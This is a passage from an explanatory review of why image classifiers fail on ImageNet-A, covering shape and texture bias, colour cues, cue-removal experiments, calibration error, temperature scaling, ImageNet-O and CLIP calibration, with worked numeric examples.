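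In the second part of the design, the network learns five prototypes for each class, which are typical patterns of features, and classifies a photograph by how closely its regions match them. The team trained this network on 20,000 photographs from ten ImageNet classes and tested it on conflict pictures from the same classes.

| Network | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture |
|---|---|---|
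| ResNet-50 | 19.1% | 55.1% |
| ResNet-50 with texture penalty | 19.1% | 48.2% |
| Prototypes without texture penalty | 16.2% | 62.8% |
| Prototypes and texture penalty | 29.8% | 29.7% |

Only the combination raised shape bias much, from about 26% to 50%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs of the ten classes fell slightly, from 99.1% to 98.2%. But the share of answers matching the texture fell by 25 percentage points, while the share matching the shape rose by only 11. More than half of the lost texture answers became answers that matched neither.

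Anilkumar Girija and colleagues tested the network on ordinary validation photographs and on conflict pictures with and without added speckle noise. They didn't test it on ImageNet-A or any other set of naturally hard photographs. The network has only ten classes, so it couldn't be evaluated on the full ImageNet-A set, but the team plans to extend the method to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The noise test is not fully independent, because speckle noise was one of the four treatments used in training.

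## Colour, and what happens when each cue is removed

Networks that rely less on texture still fail on most of ImageNet-A, so other cues must also mislead them. Colour may be one. In *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues show a picture that a classifier wrongly labels "banana" with high confidence, next to recoloured copies that it labels correctly.

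Since only the colours differ, this classifier wouldn't have made the mistake without the original colours. That is better evidence than a heatmap, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the answer changed too. But a single example picked as an illustration can't show how many of the 7,500 photographs fail for the same reason. Colour probably didn't produce the answer alone. Lemons and school buses are also yellow, so something else in the picture must have favoured "banana".

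### Recolouring a picture to change the answer

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, used a network that adds colour to greyscale pictures and adjusted it until a classifier assigned the coloured pictures to a wrong class they had chosen. The lightness of every pixel stayed the same, so the objects kept their outlines and most of their surface detail.

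When Bhattad and colleagues put no limits on the colours, the method often chose colours resembling those of the target class's usual surroundings. To make the classifier label a pretzel a "golf cart", it tinted the whole picture green, like the grass that golf carts usually stand on. To make the classifier label a car a "tench", a kind of fish, it turned the grey road blue. The researchers hypothesise that the classifier treated the blue as water.

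A more restrained version kept some of the original colours and made a ResNet-50 give the chosen wrong class for more than 99% of the pictures. When people had to pick the real photograph from a pair, they chose the recoloured one about 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Colour alone can change a classifier's prediction, but these colours came from a search that used the network's own weights. Only 29% of the images made to fool the ResNet-50 also fooled DenseNet-121, and 31% fooled VGG-19. Much of the effect was specific to one network, unlike the failures on ImageNet-A, which many networks share.

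### Accuracy in greyscale and with shifted hues

*The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) measured the effect of colour using all of ImageNet's validation photographs. The researchers converted the photographs to greyscale and, separately, rotated their hues, which moves every colour by the same angle around the colour wheel. The table gives results for ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The last column is calculated from the paper's published averages.

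| Training of ResNet-34 | Shape bias | Original colours | Greyscale | Average of nine hue rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21% | 73.9% | 62.4% | 60.5% |
| Ordinary and repainted photographs | 43% | 72.2% | 62.5% | 61.2% |
| Hardened against pixel attacks | 57% | 66.0% | 49.5% | 48.9% |
| Partly taught by an event-camera network | 38% | 69.7% | 64.6% | 64.9% |

The standard network lost 11.5 points on greyscale images and 13.4 on images with rotated hues, so changing the colours did slightly more harm than removing them. Training on repainted photographs doubled the shape bias but reduced the greyscale loss only to 9.7 points. Training the network to resist pixel attacks raised the greyscale loss to 16.5 points. Kihara and colleagues suggest that a network may rely more on colour when this training stops it from using fine texture.

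An event camera records only changes in brightness, so it mainly picks up edges. The network in the last row, which learned partly from the outputs of another network trained on such recordings, depends much less on colour, but its ordinary accuracy is four points lower.

Some of the accuracy lost in greyscale may come from unfamiliarity, since nearly all of the training photographs are in colour. A ResNet-34 that learned partly from a teacher trained on greyscale photographs scored 74.6% in colour and 69.5% in greyscale. Most ImageNet photographs evidently contain enough information to be classified without colour, even if a standard network doesn't use it well.

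Classes vary widely around these averages. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that swapping colours made a VGG-16 network misclassify at least 75% of the images in 80 ImageNet classes. Yellow dominated its heatmaps for school buses, while those for minivans mostly followed edges. Both "school bus" and "banana" are among ImageNet-A's 200 classes.

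### Colour in vision-language models

Colour can mislead a vision-language model through the text as well as the picture. Some researchers classify images using descriptions written by a language model, such as "red" and "ripe" for a strawberry. Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, point out that these words count against every strawberry in ImageNet-Sketch, whose images are all colourless line drawings. With such descriptions and no class names, a CLIP model scored 15.5% on ImageNet and 9.6% on the sketches. But with class names alone, its accuracy also fell, from 55.3% on ImageNet to 31.6% on the sketches, so the colour words may explain little of the gap.

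*On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) suggests that colour matters little to how CLIP represents a picture. When the researchers converted pictures to greyscale, the list of numbers CLIP produces for each one hardly changed, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 out of a possible 1 between the colour and greyscale versions.

A small change in similarity can change CLIP's answer. CLIP multiplies its similarities by 100 before softmax. If the similarity between a picture and one class name rises by 0.02, that class's score rises by 2, and its probability relative to any other class grows about sevenfold (exp(2) ≈ 7.4).

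Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ColorBench*, tested 32 vision-language models that answer questions about pictures. They took 493 pictures with questions whose answers don't depend on colour, and made nine recoloured versions of each by shifting the hue by 90, 180 or 270 degrees in the whole picture, in the object the question was about, or in the largest unrelated region. A model scored a point only if it answered correctly for the original and all nine recoloured versions.

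GPT-4o scored 46.2%, Gemini 2 70.7% and InternVL2.5-26B, an open model, 83.0%. The scoring makes the models look more sensitive to colour than they are, because a model gets a point only if it is right on all ten versions of a picture. A model with an independent 92.6% chance of being right on each version would get all ten right only 46% of the time (0.926^10). A model also gets no point if it fails on the original picture, even though that failure has nothing to do with recolouring. All of these models are now old, and the questions don't ask for ImageNet classes.

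Liang and colleagues also found tasks where removing colour raised accuracy. One was spotting camouflaged objects, where colour is misleading by design.

Further training can change what a network retains from a greyscale picture. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) compared image networks before and after they became part of larger models that answer questions. The researchers trained a small classifier on the networks' internal values to identify the object in greyscale pictures. The classifier's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 26.2% for a CLIP network that became part of Molmo, but only from 73.3% to 71.5% for a SigLIP network in PaliGemma. All four figures are for greyscale pictures, so the CLIP network may have lost information about objects in general rather than become more dependent on colour.

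### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues compared colour with the other cues by weakening each in turn. They used 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories, in five versions:

- the original
- cut into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled, which breaks up the overall outline
- cut into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled, which also breaks up smaller parts ("local shape")
- smoothed with a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar colour and so blurs surface detail but keeps strong edges
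- converted to greyscale

Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise. They chose from a list of category names instead of the silhouette icons that Burgert and colleagues had criticised in the cue-conflict experiment, and they could also answer "not clear". A network's answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category more than 50% probability.

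The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks retained.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| DeiT | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

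The standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the finer shuffle than from smoothing or greyscale. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on local shape, not texture. A newer training method more than doubled the accuracy the model retained after the finer shuffle, so the architecture alone doesn't explain this weakness.

Comparing the columns with each other is risky because the edits differ in strength. In the team's measurements, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the fine detail, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information. A stronger filter would presumably have lowered the texture figures. Comparing people with networks in the same column is fairer, since both saw the same pictures.

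Shuffling also adds edges that weren't in the photograph. In a control test, the team drew the seams of a shuffled picture over the original without moving any pieces. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone cut the standard ResNet-50's accuracy to 54% of its original level, and shuffling cut it to 7%. Some of the loss therefore comes from the seams, but the arrangement of the pieces clearly matters too.

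The choice of photographs is a more serious problem for the study of natural adversarial examples. Burgert and colleagues mostly used the validation photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, adding others only where a category had too few. These are close to the opposite of ImageNet-A. Several cues in such photographs usually indicate the right class, so a network can still classify them correctly when one cue is removed.

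The team's results for all 1,000 ImageNet classes suggest that this choice affected the figures. Without texture, ResNet-50 retained an average of 62% of its accuracy across these classes, compared with 80% on the selected photographs. The 1,000 classes are also harder to tell apart than the 16 categories, which could explain some of the difference.

CLIP's results are another reason not to extend the findings to hard photographs. They nearly match people's on easy photographs, but in Chopra and colleagues' tests a CLIP model of the same size scored only about 50% on ImageNet-A.

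### How a minor cue can decide the hard cases

Colour can matter little on average and still cause many of the failures in a filtered test. Suppose a network classifies 10,000 photographs, and the object's colour suggests the wrong class in 300 of them.

| | Photographs | Right in colour | Right in greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour helps or makes no difference | 9,700 | 9,200 | 8,300 |
| Colour suggests the wrong class | 300 | 0 | 200 |
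| All | 10,000 | 9,200 | 8,500 |

In greyscale, the network retains 92% of its accuracy (8,500 / 9,200), the same share as the standard ResNet-50. Colour seems to be a useful but minor cue.

Adversarial filtration would keep only the 800 photographs that the network gets wrong in colour. Of these, 300 (38%) have misleading colour, compared with only 3% of the original collection. If the other 500 stay wrong in greyscale, removing colour raises accuracy on the filtered set from 0% to 25%, although it lowers accuracy on the full collection.

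If the test instead used the 800 photographs that the network classified most confidently and correctly, it would contain none of the 300, so no cue-removal experiment on those 800 could reveal the problem. The same reasoning applies to texture, so the 80% that ResNet-50 retained without texture doesn't rule out texture as a major cause of failure on ImageNet-A.

### The missing test on ImageNet-A

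No published study seems to have removed colour, texture or shape from ImageNet-A's own photographs, though the cropping experiments removed backgrounds. Hoak and colleagues studied texture in ImageNet-A, but they inferred it from the classifier's answers and didn't alter the photographs.

A test that removes colour would need a control, because ResNet-50 starts at about 0% on ImageNet-A and any edit can only raise its score. Even zooming in on the centre helped in Taesiri and colleagues' tests. If greyscale corrected 12% of the photographs and a brightness change of similar strength corrected 10%, colour would account for few of the failures. Testing networks that weren't used to filter the photographs, such as DenseNet-121, would reduce this problem but not remove it, because they also fail on nearly all of them.

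Researchers should also record which wrong answer the network gives. A photograph misclassified as "banana" might be misclassified as "candle" once its misleading colour is removed. Accuracy would stay at zero, even though colour had caused the original answer. Comparing the drop in the network's confidence in "banana" with the drop after the control edit would reveal the effect of colour. People would also need to classify the edited photographs, in case the edits make some unrecognisable.

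### Medical images, aerial images and textiles

In some fields, colour or texture defines the classes in large part. Burgert and colleagues repeated their test with ResNet-50s trained on medical images and on aerial and satellite images. Removing colour substantially lowered accuracy on most of the medical collections, which included stained tissue, blood cells and skin. Chest X-rays were the exception because they are already greyscale. Smoothing the texture lowered accuracy much more on the aerial and satellite images than on everyday photographs, which makes sense for classes such as farmland or housing.

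Part of this contrast comes from how the networks were trained. The medical and aerial networks started from random weights, while most of the everyday-photograph networks had been pretrained on ImageNet. Everyday-photograph networks that started from random weights were also more sensitive to losing colour and texture. When the aerial networks started from ImageNet weights, the loss from removing either cue shrank by up to 20%.

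A network may rely on other cues even where texture defines the classes. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied pictures of tissue samples, textiles and ground surfaces, as well as AI-generated pictures. They split each picture into frequency components. The lowest frequencies contain broad, gradual changes such as shading, and the higher ones contain finer detail.

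ResNet-50s based most of their decisions on a few of the lowest frequencies, although higher frequencies were better predictors. Removing those low frequencies from both the training and test pictures raised accuracy by up to 10% on ordinary test pictures and by up to 40% on pictures with artificial fog. On CIFAR-10, whose classes are everyday objects, the gain was only 0.6%.

Şirin and colleagues also separated lightness from colour. Removing the low frequencies from only one didn't eliminate the shortcut, so the networks could apparently use either. An experiment that removes only colour, or only shading, could therefore miss a shortcut that both support.

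## How confidence changes on hard images

A wrong answer caused by a misleading colour or background does less harm if the classifier's confidence is low, because users can then ignore it. On ImageNet-A, confidence falls, but much less than accuracy.

### Calibration error

Calibration error measures how far a classifier's confidence is from its accuracy. Researchers sort the test photographs into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of photographs:

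calibration error = (n_1 / n) × |accuracy_1 − confidence_1| + … + (n_M / n) × |accuracy_M − confidence_M|

Here n is the total number of photographs and n_1 to n_M are the numbers in the M bins. This is how the calculation looks for a made-up network and 1,000 hard photographs:

| Bin | Photographs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 600 | 25% | 2% | 23 |
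| Medium | 300 | 55% | 4% | 51 |
| High | 100 | 85% | 6% | 79 |
| All | 1,000 | 40% | 3% | 37 |

The network is overconfident in every bin, so its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, or 40 − 3 = 37 points. The calibration error can never be smaller than this difference, but it would be larger if the network were overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others.

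Hendrycks and colleagues use a variant that squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. The result for the same network is 41.5 points.

The choice of bins also affects the estimated calibration error. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain that bins with few photographs give noisy accuracies, which push the estimate up. For one group of ResNets, the number of bins determined whether the more accurate networks seemed better or worse calibrated. Small differences between papers that use different bins are therefore weak evidence of a real difference in calibration.

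### Accuracy when a classifier can decline to answer

A classifier that can decline to answer needs to have higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The response-rate accuracy curve measures this. At a response rate of 10%, for example, it gives the accuracy on the 10% of photographs with the highest confidence. At 100%, it gives ordinary accuracy.

The network in the table is right on 6% of the images it answers at a response rate of 10%, 4.5% at 40% and 3% at 100%. The area under the curve, which is the average accuracy over all response rates, is about 4%. Even if all 30 right answers had the highest confidence, the area would be only about 14%, because there are so few of them.

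A network can be perfectly calibrated and still do badly on this measure. If it gave every answer 3% confidence and got 3% right, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

### How confident the mistakes on ImageNet-A are

Classifiers make most of their mistakes on ImageNet-A without high confidence, although people often describe the dataset as a collection of confident mistakes and its best-known examples, such as the candle mistaken for a jack-o'-lantern, encourage this. Lu and colleagues measured the average confidence of ResNets, ensembles and networks with an epinet, their add-on for estimating uncertainty, and got values between 34% and 42%. Each model gave a wrong answer with more than 95% confidence on fewer than 5% of the 7,500 photographs.

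Average confidence was at least 24 points too high, because accuracy was below 10%. Lu and colleagues' description of these confidence levels as reasonable is therefore too favourable. A well-calibrated network that classifies 90% of ordinary photographs correctly would have an average confidence of about 90% on them. On ImageNet-A, confidence is less than half that level, and accuracy is about a tenth of its level on ordinary photographs.

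The selection of the photographs explains part of the gap. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network classifies 500 photographs with 90% confidence and another 500 with 50% confidence. It misclassifies 50 of the first group and 250 of the second. On a test set made from those 300 mistakes, its average confidence is 57% and its accuracy is zero. The network looks badly overconfident on this test set, although its confidence matched its accuracy on the full collection.

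Filtering for misclassified images raises calibration error most for the networks used to select them, but also for others that share their mistakes. A large calibration error on ImageNet-A therefore shows that a ResNet is too confident when it makes this kind of mistake, but doesn't prove that it is overconfident on an unfiltered sample of difficult photographs.

### Network size and architecture

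Lu and colleagues found that larger ResNets were generally better calibrated on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same for three families of convolutional networks, and the area under the response-rate accuracy curve also grew with model size.

Adding Squeeze-and-Excitation, which Hendrycks and colleagues class as a form of self-attention, also improved both measures. But even with this addition, most of a ResNeXt-101's highest-confidence answers were evidently wrong, since the accuracy scale on the plot of its response-rate curve ends at 25%.

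A network's calibration can improve because its accuracy rises, even if its confidence doesn't fall. If average confidence stays at 40% while accuracy rises from 3% to 13%, the gap between them shrinks from 37 points to 27. Larger networks and Squeeze-and-Excitation probably improve calibration partly by raising accuracy.

In 2017, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that modern networks were poorly calibrated and that larger ones tended to be worse. Minderer and colleagues revisited this with 180 models. Larger models within most families were still slightly worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but the trend reversed for most families on heavily corrupted photographs.

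Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer were among the best-calibrated models. MLP-Mixer uses neither convolutions nor attention, so attention isn't necessary for good calibration. These models had trained on large labelled collections, but more data doesn't seem to explain their advantage. ResNet-50 models trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images before the final training on ImageNet had nearly the same calibration error on ordinary photographs, at 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 points.

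Minderer and colleagues also tested the models on ImageNet-A and other datasets with natural shifts. Models that best combined accuracy and calibration on ordinary ImageNet generally did so on these datasets too, where more accurate models tended to be better calibrated.

### Ensembles make fewer confident mistakes

Combining ResNet-50s into ensembles didn't raise accuracy on ImageNet-A, but it reduced confident mistakes. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, ensembles had the lowest share of wrong answers with over 95% confidence. The epinet also had a lower share than the ordinary ResNets.

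An ensemble that averages its members' predicted probabilities can't be more confident than its members are on average. Suppose two networks label a dragonfly "banana" with 97% and 91% confidence, while a third gives "lemon" 80% and "banana" 10%. The members' average confidence is 89%, but the ensemble still mislabels the dragonfly "banana", with only 66% confidence.

Lower confidence improves an ensemble's calibration if its members are overconfident and worsens it otherwise. Lu and colleagues found that calibration on artificially corrupted photographs got worse as they added members to the ensemble. This would happen if averaging had made the ensemble underconfident.

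A single network can also provide this benefit. Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks that were equally well calibrated on ordinary images, and found that the ensembles were no better calibrated on shifted images. These tests didn't include ImageNet-A either.

### Why temperature scaling doesn't fix the problem

Temperature scaling is a popular way to correct a network's confidence after training. It divides every score by the same number T, the temperature, before softmax:

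p_k = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

Doubling every score, as in the first section's "Persian cat" example, is the same as setting T to 0.5. Setting T to 2 lowers the confidence in that example from 72% to 57%. Neither setting changes accuracy.

Researchers choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on labelled photographs the network wasn't trained on. Minderer and colleagues, for instance, set aside a fifth of ImageNet's validation photographs for this.

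Lu and colleagues found that temperatures chosen on ordinary ImageNet photographs made every model worse on ImageNet-A. The models were already overconfident on ImageNet-A, so the temperatures were probably below 1, which would have raised their confidence further. Lu and colleagues confirm this for the ensembles. A temperature below 1 makes sense for an ensemble that averaging has made underconfident on ordinary photographs, and it also helped the larger ensembles on corrupted photographs. On ImageNet-A, however, it reverses part of the reduction in confidence that averaging had produced.

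A temperature above 1 would reduce overconfidence on ImageNet-A, but no single value can suit both ordinary and hard photographs. Lowering average confidence on the hard ones from 40% to 3% would require a temperature so high that the network spread its probability almost evenly over the 200 classes, which would make its confidence on ordinary photographs far too low. If an ordinary photograph and a hard one produce the same scores, they get the same confidence at any temperature.

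*TrustMix* (2026), a newer method, also needs only ordinary photographs for calibration. The paper reports that it had the lowest calibration error, or statistically tied for the lowest, on the most heavily corrupted ImageNet photographs, for both a ResNet-152 and a vision transformer. Its log loss results were less consistent.

Classifiers that become less confident on corrupted photographs may not do so on ImageNet-A. In Lu and colleagues' tests, confidence fell steadily as the corruption got stronger, even though the networks hadn't trained on corrupted images. Noise and blur mostly remove evidence, but a natural adversarial example may contain clear evidence for a wrong class, such as a yellow shovel next to a dragonfly, and confidence can then stay high.

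### ImageNet-O: confidence on unfamiliar objects

A classifier should also have low confidence when a photograph shows something outside its list of classes. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O to test this. They took photographs from ImageNet's larger parent collection, removed those belonging to the standard 1,000 classes, and kept the ones that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. They then picked 2,000 good-quality photographs by hand.

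The test mixes these photographs with ordinary ImageNet photographs from 200 classes, about 10,000 in all. Each photograph gets an anomaly score:

anomaly score = −(highest class probability)

The score is highest for the photographs that the classifier labels with the lowest confidence. If the score works, most of the highest-scoring photographs show foreign objects.

Precision is the share of flagged photographs that are foreign, and recall is the share of foreign photographs that are flagged. Suppose someone flags the 3,000 photographs with the highest anomaly scores, and these include 750 of the 2,000 foreign photographs. Precision is then 750 / 3,000 = 25%, and recall is 750 / 2,000 = 37.5%. Flagging more photographs raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises this trade-off in one number. A perfect ranking gives 100%, and a random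 one gives about 16.7%, the share of foreign photographs in the mixture (2,000 / 12,000).

| Network | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 15.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 18.0% |
| ResNeXt-101, wider version | 20.5% |
| Res2Net-152 | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base | 24.8% |

ResNet-50 does slightly worse than chance. DeiT-base does best, but it is still far closer to random guessing than to a perfect ranking.

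Hendrycks and colleagues tried using the highest raw score instead of the highest probability as the anomaly score, but this hardly helped. DenseNet-121's result went from 16.1% to 15.8%, and the wider ResNeXt-101's went from 20.5% to 20.6%. A ResNet with an extra branch trained to estimate its own confidence got only 14.3%. Also training a ResNet-50 to recognise how far an image had been rotated left its result at 16.2%.

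### Why confidence is higher on ImageNet-O than on ImageNet-A

Lu and colleagues found that ResNets and ensembles were more confident on ImageNet-O images, which show objects from classes the models had not learned, than on ordinary photographs of classes they had learned. The epinet did slightly better but also barely separated the two groups.

They suggest that confidence is moderate on ImageNet-A because each photograph does show one of the classes, so the network may recognise some features of the right class, which compete with distracting ones. A foreign object, by contrast, has no right class among the options, so features of one wrong class may dominate.

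The idea is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that ImageNet-O contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, so similar networks are likely to be confident on them too. The filter for ImageNet-A did not require high confidence. Consistent with this explanation, Lu and colleagues also found that larger ResNets, which differ more from the network used as the filter, were less confident on ImageNet-O but more confident on ordinary photographs. To test the original hypothesis fairly, researchers would need to measure confidence on photographs of foreign objects that no classifier had selected.

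Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, tested CLIP models on ImageNet-O and four other collections of foreign images, including plants and animals, scenes, and textures. Among models trained on data from the same source, those that were more accurate on ordinary ImageNet were also better at detecting foreign images. At equal accuracy, models trained on OpenAI's data did better on three of the five collections than models trained on LAION, a public collection of web images and captions.

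### Calibration of CLIP models

Minderer and colleagues found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. Tu and colleagues later compared 83 CLIP models, 32 of them further trained on ImageNet, with 127 other ImageNet classifiers, using test sets that included ImageNet-A and five other shifted sets. But they found that the CLIP models weren't consistently better calibrated than the others, and that the source and amount of the CLIP models' training data affected the results.

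Temperature scaling works better for CLIP than for networks trained on ImageNet. Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models*, fitted temperatures on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested the models on other images, including artworks and sketches. After scaling, the average calibration error was 5 points for the vision-language models, while that of the ImageNet networks had risen to 15. About 40 to 50 labelled images were enough to fit a temperature for a vision-language model, even when they included no examples of most classes.

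The difference may arise because CLIP wasn't trained specifically on ImageNet. A network trained on ImageNet may have unusually reliable scores on similar photographs, so a temperature chosen on them may not suit other images. However, the study didn't include ImageNet-A, where the mismatch between confidence and accuracy is larger.

*C-TPT* (2024) reports results on ImageNet-A without fitting a temperature on ordinary photographs. The table shows results for CLIP with two different image networks, a modified ResNet-50 and a mid-sized vision transformer. Calibration errors are in percentage points.

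| Test images | Accuracy, ResNet version | Calibration error, ResNet version | Same, after prompt tuning | Calibration error, transformer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 21.7% | 21.3 | 31.0 | 8.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 51.4% | 3.3 | 13.1 | 3.0 |
| Artworks | 56.0% | 2.1 | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| Sketches | 33.3% | 3.2 | 13.7 | 5.0 |

Both versions are worst calibrated on ImageNet-A. Low accuracy alone can't explain this, because the ResNet version gets only a third of the sketches right and is still well calibrated on them. Its confidence falls with its accuracy on the sketches, which lack colour and texture, but falls much less on ImageNet-A's photographs, which were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them.

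The ResNet version of CLIP has an accuracy of 21.7% on ImageNet-A. Its average confidence there can't be above 43%, because the gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the calibration error. Lu and colleagues' ResNets had an average confidence of 34% to 42%. CLIP's smaller calibration error may therefore come mostly from higher accuracy, with little difference in confidence.

### Adapting CLIP can make it overconfident

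The prompt tuning in the table adjusts the text description of the classes separately for each test photograph, to make CLIP's predictions on several altered copies of the photograph consistent and confident. This raised average accuracy across the four test sets from 40.6% to 43.5%, but it also raises confidence in wrong answers, and the average calibration error rose from 7.5 to 16.7 points.

*C-TPT* reduces the error that prompt tuning adds by keeping the descriptions of different classes further apart. It cut the average error after prompt tuning by 28% for the ResNet version and 52% for the transformer version. The ResNet version's error was still about 12 points, higher than before any tuning.

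*Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024) compared three other families of methods for adapting CLIP: learning a prompt from labelled examples, adding a small trainable network, and tuning the prompt for each test image. All three improved accuracy, but they too made calibration worse on shifted images.

Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) report in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* that training CLIP models further on ImageNet raises their calibration error. Temperature scaling corrected this for WiSE-FT and for a method that trains the final layer before the rest of the network. FLYP, which continues training with CLIP's original image-text objective, stayed overconfident even after temperature scaling.

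The same study found that SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, was robust but poorly calibrated, possibly because it scores each image-text pair separately and so is never directly trained to divide 100% probability among a list of classes. Choosing better training images improved accuracy on several tests but not calibration.

Some recent corrections adjust confidence separately for each image. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares CLIP's scores before and after further training and converts the difference into a scaling factor for that image, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. This improved calibration across 11 datasets and five training methods, including on shifted images. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests another correction on ImageNet-A and three other natural shifts and reports that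 it consistently outperformed the alternatives.

### When a model states its confidence in words

Multimodal models that answer questions in text can also state their confidence. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) uses a prompt that tells the model to study the problem, reason step by step if that helps, and finish with an answer and a separate confidence score, such as 80%. Researchers can use these percentages in the calibration formula in place of softmax probabilities.

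When a multimodal model states its confidence as a percentage, it generates that number as text, so the number needn't match the probabilities the model used to produce its answer. Tu and colleagues left these models for future work, noting that they lack a built-in confidence score for each class and might behave differently. The results for ResNets and CLIP therefore don't show whether a multimodal model's stated confidence would drop when it misclassifies an ImageNet-A image.

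Calibration error alone wouldn't show whether a model is more confident when it is right. If a model gets 90% of the photographs right and assigns 90% confidence to every answer, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. A useful test would record a label and a confidence score for each photograph, then plot the response-rate accuracy curve. It should also include ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes, to measure whether confidence falls as much as accuracy on the hard ones.

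### When declining to answer works

Whether to accept an uncertain answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a mistake has a loss of 10 units and passing the photograph to a person has a loss of 1. If a calibrated classifier has confidence p, the expected loss from answering is 10 × (1 − p), so it should answer only if p is above 90%. If the classifier is overconfident, the same threshold lets through too many mistakes.

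Accuracy can still matter more than calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared two ResNets, one with an error rate 8 points lower and the other with a calibration error 0.9 points lower. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty as long as the networks declined to answer at most 70% of the time.

The usefulness of a confidence threshold also depends on how common hard photographs are. In a made-up case, a network is given 9,500 ordinary photographs and 500 natural adversarial examples, and it answers only if its confidence is above 95%. Without the threshold, it would get 90% of the ordinary photographs and 3% of the hard ones right.

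| | Ordinary | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Mistakes without a threshold | 950 | 485 | 1,435 |
| Answers above the threshold | 5,700 | 25 | 5,725 |
| Mistakes above the threshold | 114 | 20 | 134 |

The threshold stops 465 of the 485 mistakes on hard photographs, and only 2.3% of the remaining answers are wrong. However, the network gives no answer 43% of the time. Its confidence on the hard photographs is far too high, but still low enough that nearly all of them fall below the threshold. Lu and colleagues found that confident mistakes are rare on ImageNet-A, which makes this result realistic for networks like theirs.

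The same rule would fail if every photograph were a hard one, because 20 of the 25 answers above the threshold are wrong. Raising the threshold would help only if the right answers had higher confidence than those 20 mistakes. The rule would also fail on photographs of foreign objects, like those in ImageNet-O. ResNets are more confident on these than on ordinary photographs, so a threshold high enough to reject them would also reject most ordinary photographs.
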